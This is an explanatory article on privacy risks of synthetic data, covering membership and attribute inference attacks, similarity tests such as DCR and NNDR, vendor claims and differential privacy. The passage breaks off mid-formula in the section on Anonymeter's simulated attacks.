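# Synthetic data and privacy: what generation alone protects and what differential privacy adds

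## What synthetic data is and how it can reveal real people

Synthetic data are artificial records, text or images produced by a model fitted to real data, and used or shared in place of that data. For example, a hospital might have a table with one row for each patient and columns such as age, sex, postcode and diagnosis. Outside researchers want the table, but privacy law and the hospital's promises to its patients prevent the hospital from sharing it. So the hospital fits a model to the table, uses the model to produce a second table of invented patients, and gives the researchers that one. *SoK* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026), a comparison of attacks on such tables, lists national statistical agencies, hospital systems and the financial sector among those now considering the approach.

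Synthetic data is appealing because none of the invented patients exists. But the model was trained on real patients' data, and facts about those patients can carry over into the new table. How easily that happens depends first on the model.

### How a generator produces rows

The fitted model is called the generator. Fitting means adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its output resembles the real table. Sampling means feeding the generator random numbers, which it turns into a new row, and repeating this for as many rows as the hospital wants. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main designs.

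The simplest generators record column frequencies, such as the share of patients who are female or the share who are both female and diabetic, and draw new rows that match those shares. A Bayesian network also records which columns depend on which, so it can draw an age first and then a diagnosis from the frequencies for that age. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other, one that turns random noise into rows and one that is trained to distinguish those rows from real ones. A diffusion model is trained by adding noise to real rows in steps and teaching a network to undo each step, after which the network can turn pure noise into a new row. A language model can be trained further on real rows written as text and then generate new rows in the same form.

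Fitting a generator to real data does not prevent it from copying that data. A generator that stored the hospital's table and returned its rows at random would resemble the real data perfectly, which is why Cormode and colleagues list privacy as a requirement separate from fidelity. Less extreme designs can also come close to copying. SMOTE, an older technique, picks a real row and one of its nearest neighbours, then creates a new row at a random point on the line between them. Where several people in the data are alike, the new row is nearly a duplicate of a real one. Neural networks with enough capacity can store particular records, and Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, cite several studies in which generative models memorised and reproduced individual training records.

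### Why "no row matches a real row" is a weak assurance

A hospital can compare its synthetic table with the real one and find no row in common. This shows only that no real row was copied in full. A patient worries about what a stranger could learn about her from the synthetic table, which the comparison doesn't measure.

If one patient has a diagnosis code that nobody else in the real table has, and the generator can only emit codes that occur there, a synthetic row may carry that code beside an invented age, sex and postcode. The row is far from every real row, but anyone who reads it learns that a patient with that rare diagnosis was in the hospital's data. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) reports a case of this kind, from a GAN fitted to a standard table of census records. Synthetic rows that contained uniquely identifying values were far from the real record with those values, because differences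 in the other columns made up most of the distance.

Deleting synthetic rows that match real ones does not help, and can make things worse. A fairly common combination of values ought to appear in a very large synthetic table. If the hospital has filtered out every row that equals a real one, the absence of that combination shows that somebody in the real table had it. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) warns against such filters for this reason. It also does not treat an identical match as proof of leakage, since a generator that has captured the population well will reproduce common rows by chance.

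A release can expose someone even when it contains no rows. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives the example of a company that pays its engineers €550,000 a year in total. An internal report gives the number of engineers as six and the total pay of a team containing five of them as €480,000. The sixth engineer therefore earns €70,000, though no individual's pay is stated. The board applies the same reasoning to synthetic data and AI models, which someone can query using what they already know about a person to learn something new.

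### Four kinds of attack

Researchers study these dangers by playing the stranger, and they sort their attempts by what the attacker is after.

Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a given record was in the generator's training data. An attacker who knows a neighbour's details might conclude that an HIV clinic's generator was trained on the neighbour's record, and so that the neighbour is a patient there. As Golob and colleagues point out, this attacker already knows what the record contains, so the harm comes only from what membership in the dataset implies. Membership is hardly a secret in the EDPB example, which concerns a rowing club, but for a clinic it may be the most sensitive fact.

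In attribute inference, an attacker tries to deduce an unknown field of a person's record from the known fields and the released data. For example, an attacker who knows that a patient is male, 65 and lives in postcode 30305 might deduce from the synthetic table that he has had four heart attacks. The example comes from *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Anonymeter, a widely known testing tool.

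Reconstruction goes further: the attacker tries to rebuild whole training records, such as a patient's full row with diagnosis, medication and admission dates. Golob and colleagues use the term interchangeably with attribute inference, for attacks that fill in all the hidden columns from a few known ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro reserve it for the recovery of entire records, which is the clearer use.

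Singling out, a term from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), means finding a description that fits exactly one person in the real data, such as "male, 65, postcode 30305, four heart attacks", whether or not the attacker can name him. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) defines the idea mathematically and shows that an attacker who has seen no release can often succeed by guessing. In a dataset of 365 random people, the description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one of them with probability 365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364, or about 37%. The paper therefore compares an attacker's success rate with the rate that equally broad descriptions would achieve by chance. An attacker who succeeds only 10% of the time with descriptions like "born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch, concert pianist" has learned far more from the release than one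 who succeeds 37% of the time with birthdays.

### How researchers score an attack

Chance also matters in scoring the other attacks. A membership attack usually gives each record a score and flags every record whose score exceeds some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC (the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate) summarizes all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

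The AUC is an average, and averages can be badly misleading. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) illustrated this with two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. The second is right about every user with probability 50.05%. Both have the same overall accuracy, but the first destroys the privacy of some real people and the second is useless. The AUC of the first is barely above one half. They also ran a common attack against an image classifier, flagging the images on which the classifier made the smallest errors. The attack guessed membership correctly 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images it rated likeliest to be members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members.

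Their remedy was to report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. An example shows why the false positive rate has to be so low. Suppose 1,000 people in a town are patients of a clinic and 100,000 are not. An attack that flags half of the patients and 5% of everyone else picks out 500 patients and 5,000 others, so about one flag in eleven is correct. An attack that flags only a tenth of the patients but 0.1% of everyone else picks out 100 of each, so half of its flags are correct, which would make it more useful to a blackmailer or an insurer.

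This way of scoring has become the convention for membership attacks. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats the AUC as a supplement. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two attacks that both have an AUC of about 0.81, but at a very low false positive rate one found 2.76% of members and the other found far fewer. The EDPB draft takes a similar legal position, in which a method that correctly infers the salary of one employee in a large organisation does not count as effective if it gives no way of telling which of its answers is correct.

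The natural measure of attribute inference is the share of hidden values that the attacker guesses correctly, but it too needs a baseline. If 95% of patients do not have a disease, an attacker who always guesses "no" is right 95% of the time. Golob and colleagues correct for this by giving more credit for correctly guessing a rare value than a common one, so an attacker who always guesses the most common value in a yes-or-no column scores 50 out of 100, no matter how rare the other value is.

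### What the attacker has to work with

A score also depends on what the attacker can access. Cormode and colleagues distinguish three main levels. The lowest is no-box access, where the attacker has only the synthetic data, like anyone who downloads a published table. With black-box access, the attacker can query the generator and draw as many new rows as they like, and some products let them set conditions, such as "women over 90 in this postcode". With white-box access, the attacker has the generator's full parameters, as happens when an organisation releases the model itself.

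The middle level has become more common. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, synthetic data companies between 2018 and 2022 mostly produced one dataset and discarded the generator, whereas current products let customers query the generator directly. A low score for an attacker who had only one published table is therefore poor evidence that a service answering unlimited requests protects privacy.

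Attackers with the same access can differ in what they already know. An attacker may know a few fields about one person, hold similar data from the same population, or know which algorithm the hospital used. In the strongest case that researchers consider, the attacker knows every training record except the one in question.

### Facts about people in general and facts about one person

Even a correct and confident inference about a patient does not necessarily mean that her record leaked. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, give the example of Rick, an imagined smoker who takes part in a medical study in the early 1950s. The study concludes that smoking causes lung cancer, and Rick's insurer, knowing that he smokes, raises his premium. The study has harmed Rick, but it would have reached the same conclusion without him,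 and his premium would still have risen. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) gives a starker example, based on one by the computer scientists Dwork and Pottenger, in which a millennial smoker pays more because of statistics published in 1954, decades before they were born and could have had a record to leak.

By contrast, an outsider can sometimes learn something about Rick only because his record went into the data. We can tell the cases apart by imagining two releases, one produced from the full dataset and one from a copy without Rick's record. An inference about him that works equally well from both releases rests on other people's data, while one that works only from the first rests on his. The EDPB draft describes this comparison as one way to show whether data relate to a person, and differential privacy (DP) puts a numerical limit on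 how far two such releases may differ. In what follows, leakage means only what someone can learn because a particular person's record was included.

Rerunning a generator without each person in turn takes a lot of computation, so researchers often compare attacks on people whose records trained the generator with attacks on people from the same population whose records did not. Golob and colleagues did this with 1,000 rows of census data, hiding from the attacker only whether each person's income was high or low. Against Synthpop, a statistical generator, the attacks scored 73.7 on people in the training data and 72.1 on people outside it. Against TabDDPM, a diffusion model, they scored 86.4 and 72.9. The scores for people outside the training data were similar because income is fairly predictable from things like education and occupation. Using people's records for training exposed them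 by an extra 13.5 points with TabDDPM and by only 1.6 with Synthpop, a gap within sampling noise.

The EU's earlier guidance, from 2014, used a broader definition. As *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) points out, it counted any attribute that one could infer about a person as a sign that the data related to that person. The smoking study would fail under that definition, and a rule that strict would forbid most useful statistics. But the narrower definition leaves out some harms. Golob and colleagues observe that a correct guess about someone's income or illness can hurt them whether or not they were in the data. A hospital may have good reasons to withhold a table that leaks nothing in the narrow sense, because of what others could do with its general findings.

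There are three views on how to keep leakage small. The first is that generating synthetic data is enough. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in a passage that Ganev and De Cristofaro quote, held that synthesis makes any attack "virtually impossible". Giomi and colleagues hold instead that some risk always remains and that whoever releases the data must measure it afterwards. Others accept only a mathematical bound, such as differential privacy, that holds against attacks nobody has yet tried. These views differ on whether the randomness of sampling protects anyone, what a failed attack or a reassuring similarity score can establish about people whom nobody tested, and whether a formal bound is worth the loss of accuracy.

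## The view that generation itself protects people, and where it is relied on

The view that generation is enough to protect people is as old as synthetic data. Robertson (2026), in *Making it up carefully*, an IBM article, traces it to 1993, when the Harvard statistician Donald Rubin wanted to analyse the 1990 US Census, whose records included addresses and Social Security numbers. Rubin was known for multiple imputation, a method for handling unanswered survey questions in which a statistician fits a model to the answers people gave and draws several plausible values for each missing one. Rubin proposed, in effect, to treat the whole population's data as missing and fill it in the same way.

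In *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?*, Snoke (2026) describes a method in which a statistical agency fits a model to its confidential survey records, uses the model to simulate an entire synthetic population, and publishes several samples drawn from that population. An analyst repeats the same calculation on each sample, and the spread of the results shows how much uncertainty the modelling has added. Agencies later combined simulation and sampling into one step, and some now publish a single synthetic dataset.

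In 2004, Reiter's *Simultaneous Use of Multiple Imputation for Missing Data and Disclosure Limitation* called it "nearly impossible" to identify people when the published values are not the ones they gave. A statistics textbook goes further in its section *Other applications*, which credits Rubin's proposal with "the obvious advantage of zero disclosure risk". Few people checked these claims. According to Snoke, researchers in the field's second and third decades worked mainly on making synthetic data accurate, and practitioners largely assumed that "fake" records carried no risk.

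That assumption applied mostly to fully synthetic data, in which the model produces every value. Agencies also publish partially synthetic data, which keep the real respondents and replace only the values most likely to identify them, such as exact age or place of birth. *SIESTA Concepts*, a September 2026 explainer from EOSC-SIESTA, an EU-funded project on sensitive research data, classifies partially synthetic data as personal data in most cases but describes a fully synthetic dataset as "made up of people who never existed".

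The strongest official claim comes from the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), which called it "virtually impossible" to identify the original observations from synthetic data. Di Girolamo, Hledik and Pagano (2024) made the claim in their test of software that the Commission wanted to use to publish synthetic versions of confidential financial data. They argued that synthesis reduces the data to "a limited set of parameters" and builds a new dataset from those, so the original observations "are simply no longer there".

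### Why generation seems to protect

People who hold this view usually compare synthetic data with what an organisation would otherwise share, which is real rows with the names removed. If a hospital publishes such a table, someone who knows a neighbour's age, postcode and admission date can look for the row with those values and read the diagnosis. In a fully synthetic table no row belongs to a real person, and Snoke notes that researchers do not consider it meaningful to link a fully synthetic record to a person in this traditional way. The company MOSTLY AI bases its marketing on the same point, promising "no one-to-one relation between original and synthetic data".

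Ganev and De Cristofaro describe, and then reject, a further argument based on randomness. Each synthetic row comes from a random draw, so two runs of one generator give different tables, and the variation can blur unique or rare people. On this view, an attacker who finds a 97-year-old with an unusual diagnosis can't be sure whether the record reflects a real patient or arose by chance.

The JRC's point about parameters is persuasive for simple generators. A table of 10,000 patients and 20 numerical columns holds 200,000 values. A simple generator might keep the average and spread of each column and the correlation between every pair of columns, which is 230 numbers in all. Nobody can rebuild 200,000 unrelated values from 230 numbers, so most of the detail about each patient is lost.

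But the argument depends on how many numbers the generator stores. A neural network can easily have more parameters than the table has values, and then the counting argument no longer applies. Snoke thinks opinion shifted because copying, which seemed unlikely to be a serious problem with older statistical models, became one when people began using much larger models that can overfit. A small model can still pose a privacy risk. For example, a generator that stores each column's highest value to keep synthetic values within a plausible range has stored the age of the oldest patient.

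The last part of the case is usefulness. Older techniques protect people by grouping ages into bands, cutting postcodes short and deleting unusual rows. A good generator can keep exact ages and the relations between columns. In *Multipurpose synthetic population for policy applications*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Hradec, Craglia and colleagues (2022) judged that synthetic data can offer the best value for effort among privacy techniques. MOSTLY AI, whose software they tried, recounts that they trained it on half a million real cancer records, generated two million synthetic ones, and concluded that the result "can be shared freely". The synthetic records had also passed privacy tests, so that conclusion did not rest on generation alone. Ganev and De Cristofaro identify the Commission's tests on synthetic cancer records as similarity metrics, which score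 how close synthetic rows are to training rows.

### Releases of health and administrative data

A release can be called generation-based obfuscation if its main defence is replacing real records with generated ones and nobody states a bound on how much can leak. Most releases also add other protections, which vary considerably.

The Simulacrum is a synthetic version of England's cancer registry, which records every cancer diagnosed in the country, with up to 1,000 items for each tumour. Anyone may download the Simulacrum, but researchers who want the real records must apply to NHS England, and they get only anonymised data unless they have specific legal and ethical approvals. Health Data Insight, the social enterprise that made the Simulacrum, explains in *Background* that access to it needs few of those controls because artificial records cannot identify a real person. Its *Protecting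 patient confidentiality* promises research "without any risk to patient confidentiality" and tells patients who want their data left out that the Simulacrum doesn't contain it and that any resemblance to a real person is due to chance. Patients who still object can ask to leave the cancer registry itself.

The Simulacrum has a better defence than this answer suggests. Health Data Insight built its generator from statistical summaries instead of training it directly on patients' rows. Each summary covered a group of at least 50 similar records, and the public health authority considered the summaries safe enough to publish examples of them. The minimum of 50 keeps any one patient's influence on a summary small, and it would normally stop a diagnosis that only one person has from reaching the synthetic table. But it does not bound what the summaries can reveal together. If two groups overlap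 and differ by one patient, subtracting one summary from the other reveals that patient's values, just as subtraction revealed the sixth engineer's pay in the EDPB's example. Snoke also points out that sampling gives people some cover, because someone who is unique in a sample may not be unique in the population. Patients in the Simulacrum's source data lack this cover because the registry includes every cancer patient in England.

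The US government was more cautious with the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), a database of patient records from many American hospitals. The National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), which runs it, offers the data at several levels. The most detailed level includes real dates and postcodes. NCATS's *N3C Data Access Requirements* (2025) limits this level to researchers at US institutions who sign a data use agreement, complete two kinds of training, and obtain NCATS's approval for the project and a letter from their own ethics board. The synthetic level contains data that "resemble patient information statistically but are not actual patient data", according to NCATS's *Data Overview*.

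MDClone, which supplied the software, advertised the partnership as giving access to a wider dataset "without privacy risk". Besides sampling, the software removed category values that only a few patients shared. NCATS did not treat the result as free of risk. The synthetic data was kept in the same secure system as the real data, and SC CTSI's *About the Data*, a guide for researchers in Southern California, appears to list it as closed to research and open only for teaching data science. Users still need an account, a signed agreement, security training and an approved request.

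The Commission's financial data went into the Data Hub, part of an online platform where firms can test products and train AI models on synthetic versions of national financial supervisors' data. Each supervisor can run the software on its own premises, so the real data never leave. The JRC's summary of the 2024 tests described the result as future open data. The terms on the European Commission's *Data Hub* page are stricter. Firms must log in and request access, and they may not share the datasets outside their organisation.

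Synthesized, the company that won the tender, says the Commission needed "unbreakable privacy protection" and that its software makes it impossible to identify real records. The same account reports that attempts to identify the original records failed "and fewer than 10% were identified", which contradicts the claim of impossibility because it implies that some were identified. The share could be far below 10%, and some of the identifications may be lucky guesses, but nobody can tell whether the figure is reassuring without knowing the number of records, the definition of "identified" and the success rate expected from guessing.

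### Commercial tools

Most organisations buy a generator instead of building one, so the protection people get depends largely on what vendors offer. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) has the most detailed survey, covering the public claims of twelve companies. Eleven said their products complied with privacy laws such as the GDPR, although no standard exists for showing that synthetic data does. Six of the twelve did not support differential privacy (DP), and offered as assurance the results of similarity tests or of filters that delete synthetic rows too close to real ones. DP was more common among the larger and better-funded companies. Ganev worked for Hazy, one of the listed vendors that did offer DP, though readers can check the entries against the companies' own pages.

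*Position* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) covers seven vendors, all of which also appear in the earlier survey, so comparing the two shows what changed.

| Vendor | DP in the 2023 survey | DP in the 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gretel | yes | optional, with adjustable strength |
| Tonic.ai | yes | optional, off by default |
| YData | yes | optional, with a choice of ε |
| Hazy (now sold through SAS) | yes | mentioned, without outside evidence |
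| DataCebo | no | yes, with a stated ε and a tool to measure leakage |
| Syntho | no | no |
| MOSTLY AI | no | conflicting entries |

The 2026 paper contradicts itself on MOSTLY AI, listing optional DP in its summary table but none in its appendix. Some of its other labels are also loose. The summary describes Syntho as "audited" on the evidence that experts at the software company SAS approved the quality of its data for building models, which does not show whether the data leak. MOSTLY AI's SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates show that a company handles data securely, but a company can do that and still sell a generator that copies its customers' records. Zhao and colleagues note that the certificates do not verify the privacy of the synthetic output.

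DataCebo's change suggests that the market has moved somewhat towards formal limits. But a vendor that offers DP may still leave most customers without it. Tonic.ai's default settings, for example, don't include it. Synthesized was also among the vendors with DP in the 2023 survey, yet its explanation of why the Data Hub is safe doesn't mention DP. Synthesized relies instead on the JRC's argument that the original observations no longer exist.

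### Machine-learning papers

Researchers also use synthetic data in place of data they cannot share, and Zhao and colleagues studied how often researchers treat this as a privacy measure in itself. They collected 18,205 papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at three large conferences, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning) and ACL (language processing), and searched the full texts for keywords. They counted a paper as using synthetic data if it contained a phrase such as "synthetic data" or "LLM-generated data", or a weaker one such as "pseudo-labels" close to a word like "dataset". They excluded papers that only ran simulations.

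A second search looked for privacy language, including "privacy-preserving", "GDPR", "personal data" and any word beginning with "anonym". A third looked for signs that the researchers had backed up that language, either with a formal method such as DP or by testing the data with an attack such as membership inference. The audit put papers with synthetic data and privacy language, but no such backing and no mention of access controls, in a category called privacy by generation.

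Zhao and colleagues describe the share of synthetic-data papers that invoke privacy without verification as substantial at all three conferences. At ICML in 2025, only a small minority of papers that used synthetic data combined privacy language with a formal guarantee or an attack. Nearly every NeurIPS paper contains privacy language, which they attribute largely to the ethics and reproducibility statements that the conference requires of every paper, whatever its topic. NeurIPS supplied 9,321 of the papers, slightly more than half, so for that part of the sample privacy language is almost no guide to what the authors were claiming.

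The keywords cause errors in both directions. Zhao and colleagues meant to undercount papers that rely on generation for privacy, and in one respect they surely did, because the search counts "epsilon", "delta" and "Laplace" as references to formal privacy, and mathematical papers often use these words for other purposes. But the search doesn't check that the privacy language concerns the synthetic data. If a team trains a chatbot on machine-written instructions and mentions in passing that it anonymised its volunteers, its paper would be put in the privacy-by-generation category even though the team never claimed that generation protects privacy. So the audit is good evidence that papers that use synthetic data and mention privacy seldom test it, but it doesn't show how many researchers believe that generation protects people.

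Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) list six recent papers from three leading conferences that propose diffusion or language models for generating tables, and whose only evidence for privacy was based on similarity to the training data. According to Zhao and colleagues, all three conferences' author instructions call for responsible data collection and compliance with the law, but do not specify how to support a privacy claim about synthetic data.

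### Synthetic data as a way to reduce exposure

Many people who work with synthetic data claim only that it is a practical way to let fewer people handle real records. The idea for the Simulacrum came from a cancer doctor, Matt Williams, who suggested in 2014 that researchers could write their queries on an anonymous copy and, once they had approval, have someone run them on the real registry, so that the researchers would never need the patients' records. Health Data Insight still recommends this, and warns users not to base clinical decisions or epidemiological conclusions on the Simulacrum alone, because it captures complex patterns poorly.

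The same reasoning applies outside medicine. Robertson describes a team in San Antonio that studies how houses trap heat, which requires sensors and cameras inside people's homes. The team has equipped about 20 homes and simulates others, which doesn't require more families to give up privacy.

Synthetic data can reduce the exposure of real records even if it is not anonymous, because fewer people need a copy of the real table. An employee can lose a copy, a hacker can steal it, or a curious colleague can browse it. If 200 researchers explore a synthetic version and five go on to the real one, 195 copies of the real table are never made. A researcher who receives synthetic rows instead of real ones will also usually learn much less about a patient, and she cannot learn more than she could have from the real rows, because the generator had no other source of information about that patient.

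The comparison changes when synthetic data reach people who would never have been given the real data, because anything the synthetic table reveals about the patients is new to them. If the table is public, these people include anyone with a grudge or a commercial interest. The modest claim is therefore strongest where synthetic data replace real data for the same users under the same sort of agreement, as in N3C. It is weaker for a public download, where the table itself has to provide the protection.

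Most official guidance takes this cautious version of the view. The NHS tells developers that "some" synthetic data is neither personal data nor confidential patient information, which implies that some is. EOSC-SIESTA says that fully synthetic data may fall outside the legal definition of personal data, depending on the case. The JRC published a policy brief, *AI Generated Synthetic Data in Policy Applications* (2024), less than three months after its researchers used the phrase "virtually impossible". In it, the JRC called synthetic copies "a privacy-safe alternative" but also asked for rigorous quality controls and governance.

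Zhao and colleagues accept synthetic data as a rule of thumb for reducing exposure, and they accept that formal audits may be impractical in many such settings. They ask researchers to state whether they are using it that way or as evidence that people are protected, and to support the second claim with a defined threat and some proof. The two uses are easy to confuse in practice. Health Data Insight uses the Simulacrum as a rehearsal for work on the real registry, which fits the more modest use, but on the same website it promises the public that the Simulacrum carries no risk at all.

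## The view that risk should be measured after generation

Other people accept that a generator can leak, and conclude that anyone releasing synthetic data should test it for leakage first. In an article announcing that its software now supports differential privacy (DP), MOSTLY AI calls them the "empirical camp", in contrast to a "theoretical camp" that recognises only DP as a valid definition of privacy. The empirical camp holds that synthetic data can be truly anonymous without a mathematical guarantee if they pass the right measurements and simulated attacks. MOSTLY AI leans towards this camp. Its software leaves DP off by default, which clears up the conflicting entries in the 2026 vendor comparison, and the company wants people to test every privacy claim, including those based on DP.

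### Why test instead of relying on a guarantee

One of the camp's complaints is that outsiders can't check a DP claim, because DP is a property of the procedure that produced the data, and a synthetic table doesn't show which procedure the vendor ran. Platzer, who worked at MOSTLY AI, and Reutterer make a milder version of this point in *Holdout-Based Empirical Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021), where they say that someone has to inspect the algorithm and its code to validate the claim. The complaint is fair against closed commercial software, but experts can read a generator whose code is public. Tests also require trust. A hospital can test its synthetic table by comparing it with the real one, but a researcher who downloads the synthetic table can't repeat the test, so she has to trust the hospital's result, just as she would have to trust a DP claim.

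The camp also argues that many DP guarantees are too weak to mean much. Under a guarantee with parameter ε (epsilon), one person's data can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. MOSTLY AI points out that this factor is 22,026 when ε is 10 and about 485 million when ε is 20. When ε is 10, a synthetic table that had a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing without a patient's record could have a 22% chance of appearing with it. This is an argument against large values of ε, not against DP itself, but researchers disagree about what counts as large. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that treat values anywhere from 0.1 to 10 as small or acceptable.

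A large ε doesn't prove that much has leaked, either, because ε describes the worst case. MOSTLY AI says that the leakage found in practice is often orders of magnitude smaller. Experiments by Giomi and colleagues show that ε can be only loosely related to measured risk. They trained CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables, with and without DP. On records from the 1940 US census they used an ε of 28, which permits a factor of more than a trillion and so guarantees almost no privacy. Yet the risk that an attacker could link two pieces of information about one person was 4.5 times as high without DP as with it. On Texas hospital records they used a much stricter ε of 11, and the measured risks were similar with and without DP.

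A gap between the bound and the measurements may mean that the bound is far too pessimistic or that the attacks are too weak to detect what leaked. We can't tell which from the measurements.

European law gives this view some support. Under the GDPR, whether data are anonymous depends on the means that someone is "reasonably likely" to use to identify a person, given the cost, time and available technology. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026) infer that testers should model what an attacker could realistically achieve rather than a hypothetical extreme.

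MOSTLY AI compares privacy to car safety, where people care about how a car performs in practice, not in theory. The comparison only partly holds, because crash tests reproduce known kinds of collision, while attackers invent new methods and can use them on a table published years earlier.

### How the similarity tests work

To run a similarity test, the hospital sets aside the records of a random subset of its patients, the holdout set, and trains the generator on the rest. It then uses three measures to compare the synthetic records and the held-out records with the training records.

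The identical match share (IMS) is the share of synthetic rows that have an exact copy in the training data. Some matches are inevitable. MOSTLY AI gives the example of a bank's customer table with only two columns, age and gender. Two separate samples of 500 real customers might have 5% of their rows in common, so one should expect a similar share between 500 synthetic customers and 500 real ones.

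The distance to closest record (DCR) also covers near-copies. For a row s and the training data T, it is

DCR(s) = the smallest value of dist(s, t) over all rows t in T.

The distance, dist, usually combines the differences in the numerical columns with a count of the categorical columns in which the two rows disagree.

The nearest neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) divides the distance to the closest training row by the distance to the second closest:

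NNDR(s) = distance to nearest row ÷ distance to second-nearest row.

A ratio near 1 means the row is about equally close to two real people, while a ratio near 0 means it is much closer to one person than to anyone else. MOSTLY AI added this measure to protect unusual people. Its example is an 87-year-old man who is 212 cm tall and has eight children. Taking a few centimetres off his height would do little to hide him, because nobody else in the data is like him.

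The passing rules compare the closest rows, since that is where copying would show up. According to *The DCR Delusion*, the usual method is to take the 5th percentile, the value below which the smallest 5% of the distances fall. The synthetic data pass if

- the 5th percentile of DCR for synthetic rows is at least as large as for holdout rows;
- the 5th percentile of NNDR for synthetic rows is at least as large as for holdout rows;
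- the synthetic rows have no more identical matches with the training data than the holdout rows have.

Practice varies, and some people use only one of the rules. MOSTLY AI requires a dataset to pass all three.

Suppose a hospital records the age, number of nights in hospital and diabetes status of 200 patients. It trains a generator on 100 of them, holds out the other 100, and generates 100 synthetic patients. The distance between two patients is the difference in age plus the difference in nights, plus 1 if only one of them has diabetes. One synthetic patient is 71, stayed four nights and has diabetes. The closest training patient is 70, stayed three nights and has diabetes, so the distance to closest record (DCR) is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The second closest is 73, stayed five nights and doesn't have diabetes, so the distance is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The nearest neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) is the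 closest distance divided by the second closest, or 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

The hospital repeats this for every synthetic and every held-out patient and sorts the results. With 100 patients, the 5th percentile is the fifth-smallest value.

| Comparison with the training patients | Held-out patients | Synthetic patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical matches | 2 | 1 | pass (1 is no more than 2) |
| Five smallest DCRs | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | pass (3 is at least 2) |
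| Five smallest NNDRs | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.33, 0.40 | 0, 0.20, 0.33, 0.50, 0.50 | pass (0.50 is at least 0.40) |

The synthetic table passes even though one synthetic patient is identical to a real one. Two held-out patients also match training patients exactly, and the generator played no part in those matches. With only three columns, a couple of matches are likely by chance.

Platzer and Reutterer's article is the journal version of the 2021 paper that warned against deleting exact matches. They check whether each synthetic row's closest real row is in the training data or in a holdout set of the same size, and they split ties equally. If 44 of 100 synthetic patients are closer to a training patient, 42 are closer to a held-out patient and 14 are equally close to both, the share closer to the training data is 44 + 7 = 51%. A generator that had learned nothing specific to its training patients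 would score about 50%, so 51% is well within the range expected by chance.

### What a pass is evidence of

The holdout set is the best idea in these tests because it shows how close two strangers from the same population tend to be in a given table. Any fixed minimum distance would be arbitrary, since all rows are close together in a table with three columns and far apart in a table with a hundred. If synthetic patients are no closer to the training patients than held-out patients are, the patterns of the population are enough to explain why they resemble real people.

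Platzer and Reutterer say that a share near 50% gives everyone in the data "plausible deniability", because people outside the training data resemble the synthetic rows just as much, so a resemblance can't show that a particular person was in it. Their experiments suggest that the test catches copying. They fitted seven generators, including MOSTLY AI's, to four public datasets, and all but Synthpop scored close to 50%. They also made noisy copies of the real rows by replacing some values with values from other rows. These copies remained suspiciously close to the training data until the noise had destroyed most of their usefulness.

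MOSTLY AI goes further and treats data that pass all three tests as anonymous. This is a much stronger conclusion to draw from comparing whole tables, and *The DCR Delusion* reports successful attacks on tables that passed.

MOSTLY AI concedes that it relies on similarity tests for routine runs because a better test, developed by the Austrian security centre SBA Research, is too slow to run every time. The better test requires new synthetic data for each person it covers. Testers generate several synthetic datasets from the full data and several more from a copy without that person. They then train models on each dataset to predict a sensitive column, and check whether the models predict the person's value better when the person's record was included. This is an experimental version of the comparison between releases with and without Rick's record. MOSTLY AI reports that, on a public dataset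 about choice of contraception, including a person made no measurable difference to models trained on the synthetic data, but did affect models trained directly on the real data.

### Simulated attacks

Anonymeter, a tool that Giomi and colleagues built at the synthetic data company Statice, measures how well an attacker could use the published table to single out a person, link records that belong to the same person, or infer a hidden value. EU regulators listed these three risks in 2014.

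For singling out, the software looks for descriptions that fit exactly one synthetic row, because what is rare in the synthetic data may also be rare in the real data. One such description, from a census dataset, was a husband of Asian or Pacific Islander origin with a bachelor's degree, a capital loss of at least $1,902 and the Philippines as his country. The software then checks whether the description also fits exactly one real person.

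In a linkability attack, the attacker has two lists that cover the same people, such as one with gender and postcode and another with age and number of heart attacks. For each entry, the attacker finds the closest synthetic row using only that list's columns. If an entry from each list leads to the same synthetic row, the attacker guesses that the two entries belong to one person. In an inference attack, the attacker knows some of a person's values, finds the synthetic row that best fits them, and copies the missing value from it.

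Anonymeter runs each attack in three ways. The main attack targets people in the training data, the control attack targets people in a holdout set, and the naive attack guesses at random. The risk is

R = (r_train − r_control) ÷ (1 − r_control),

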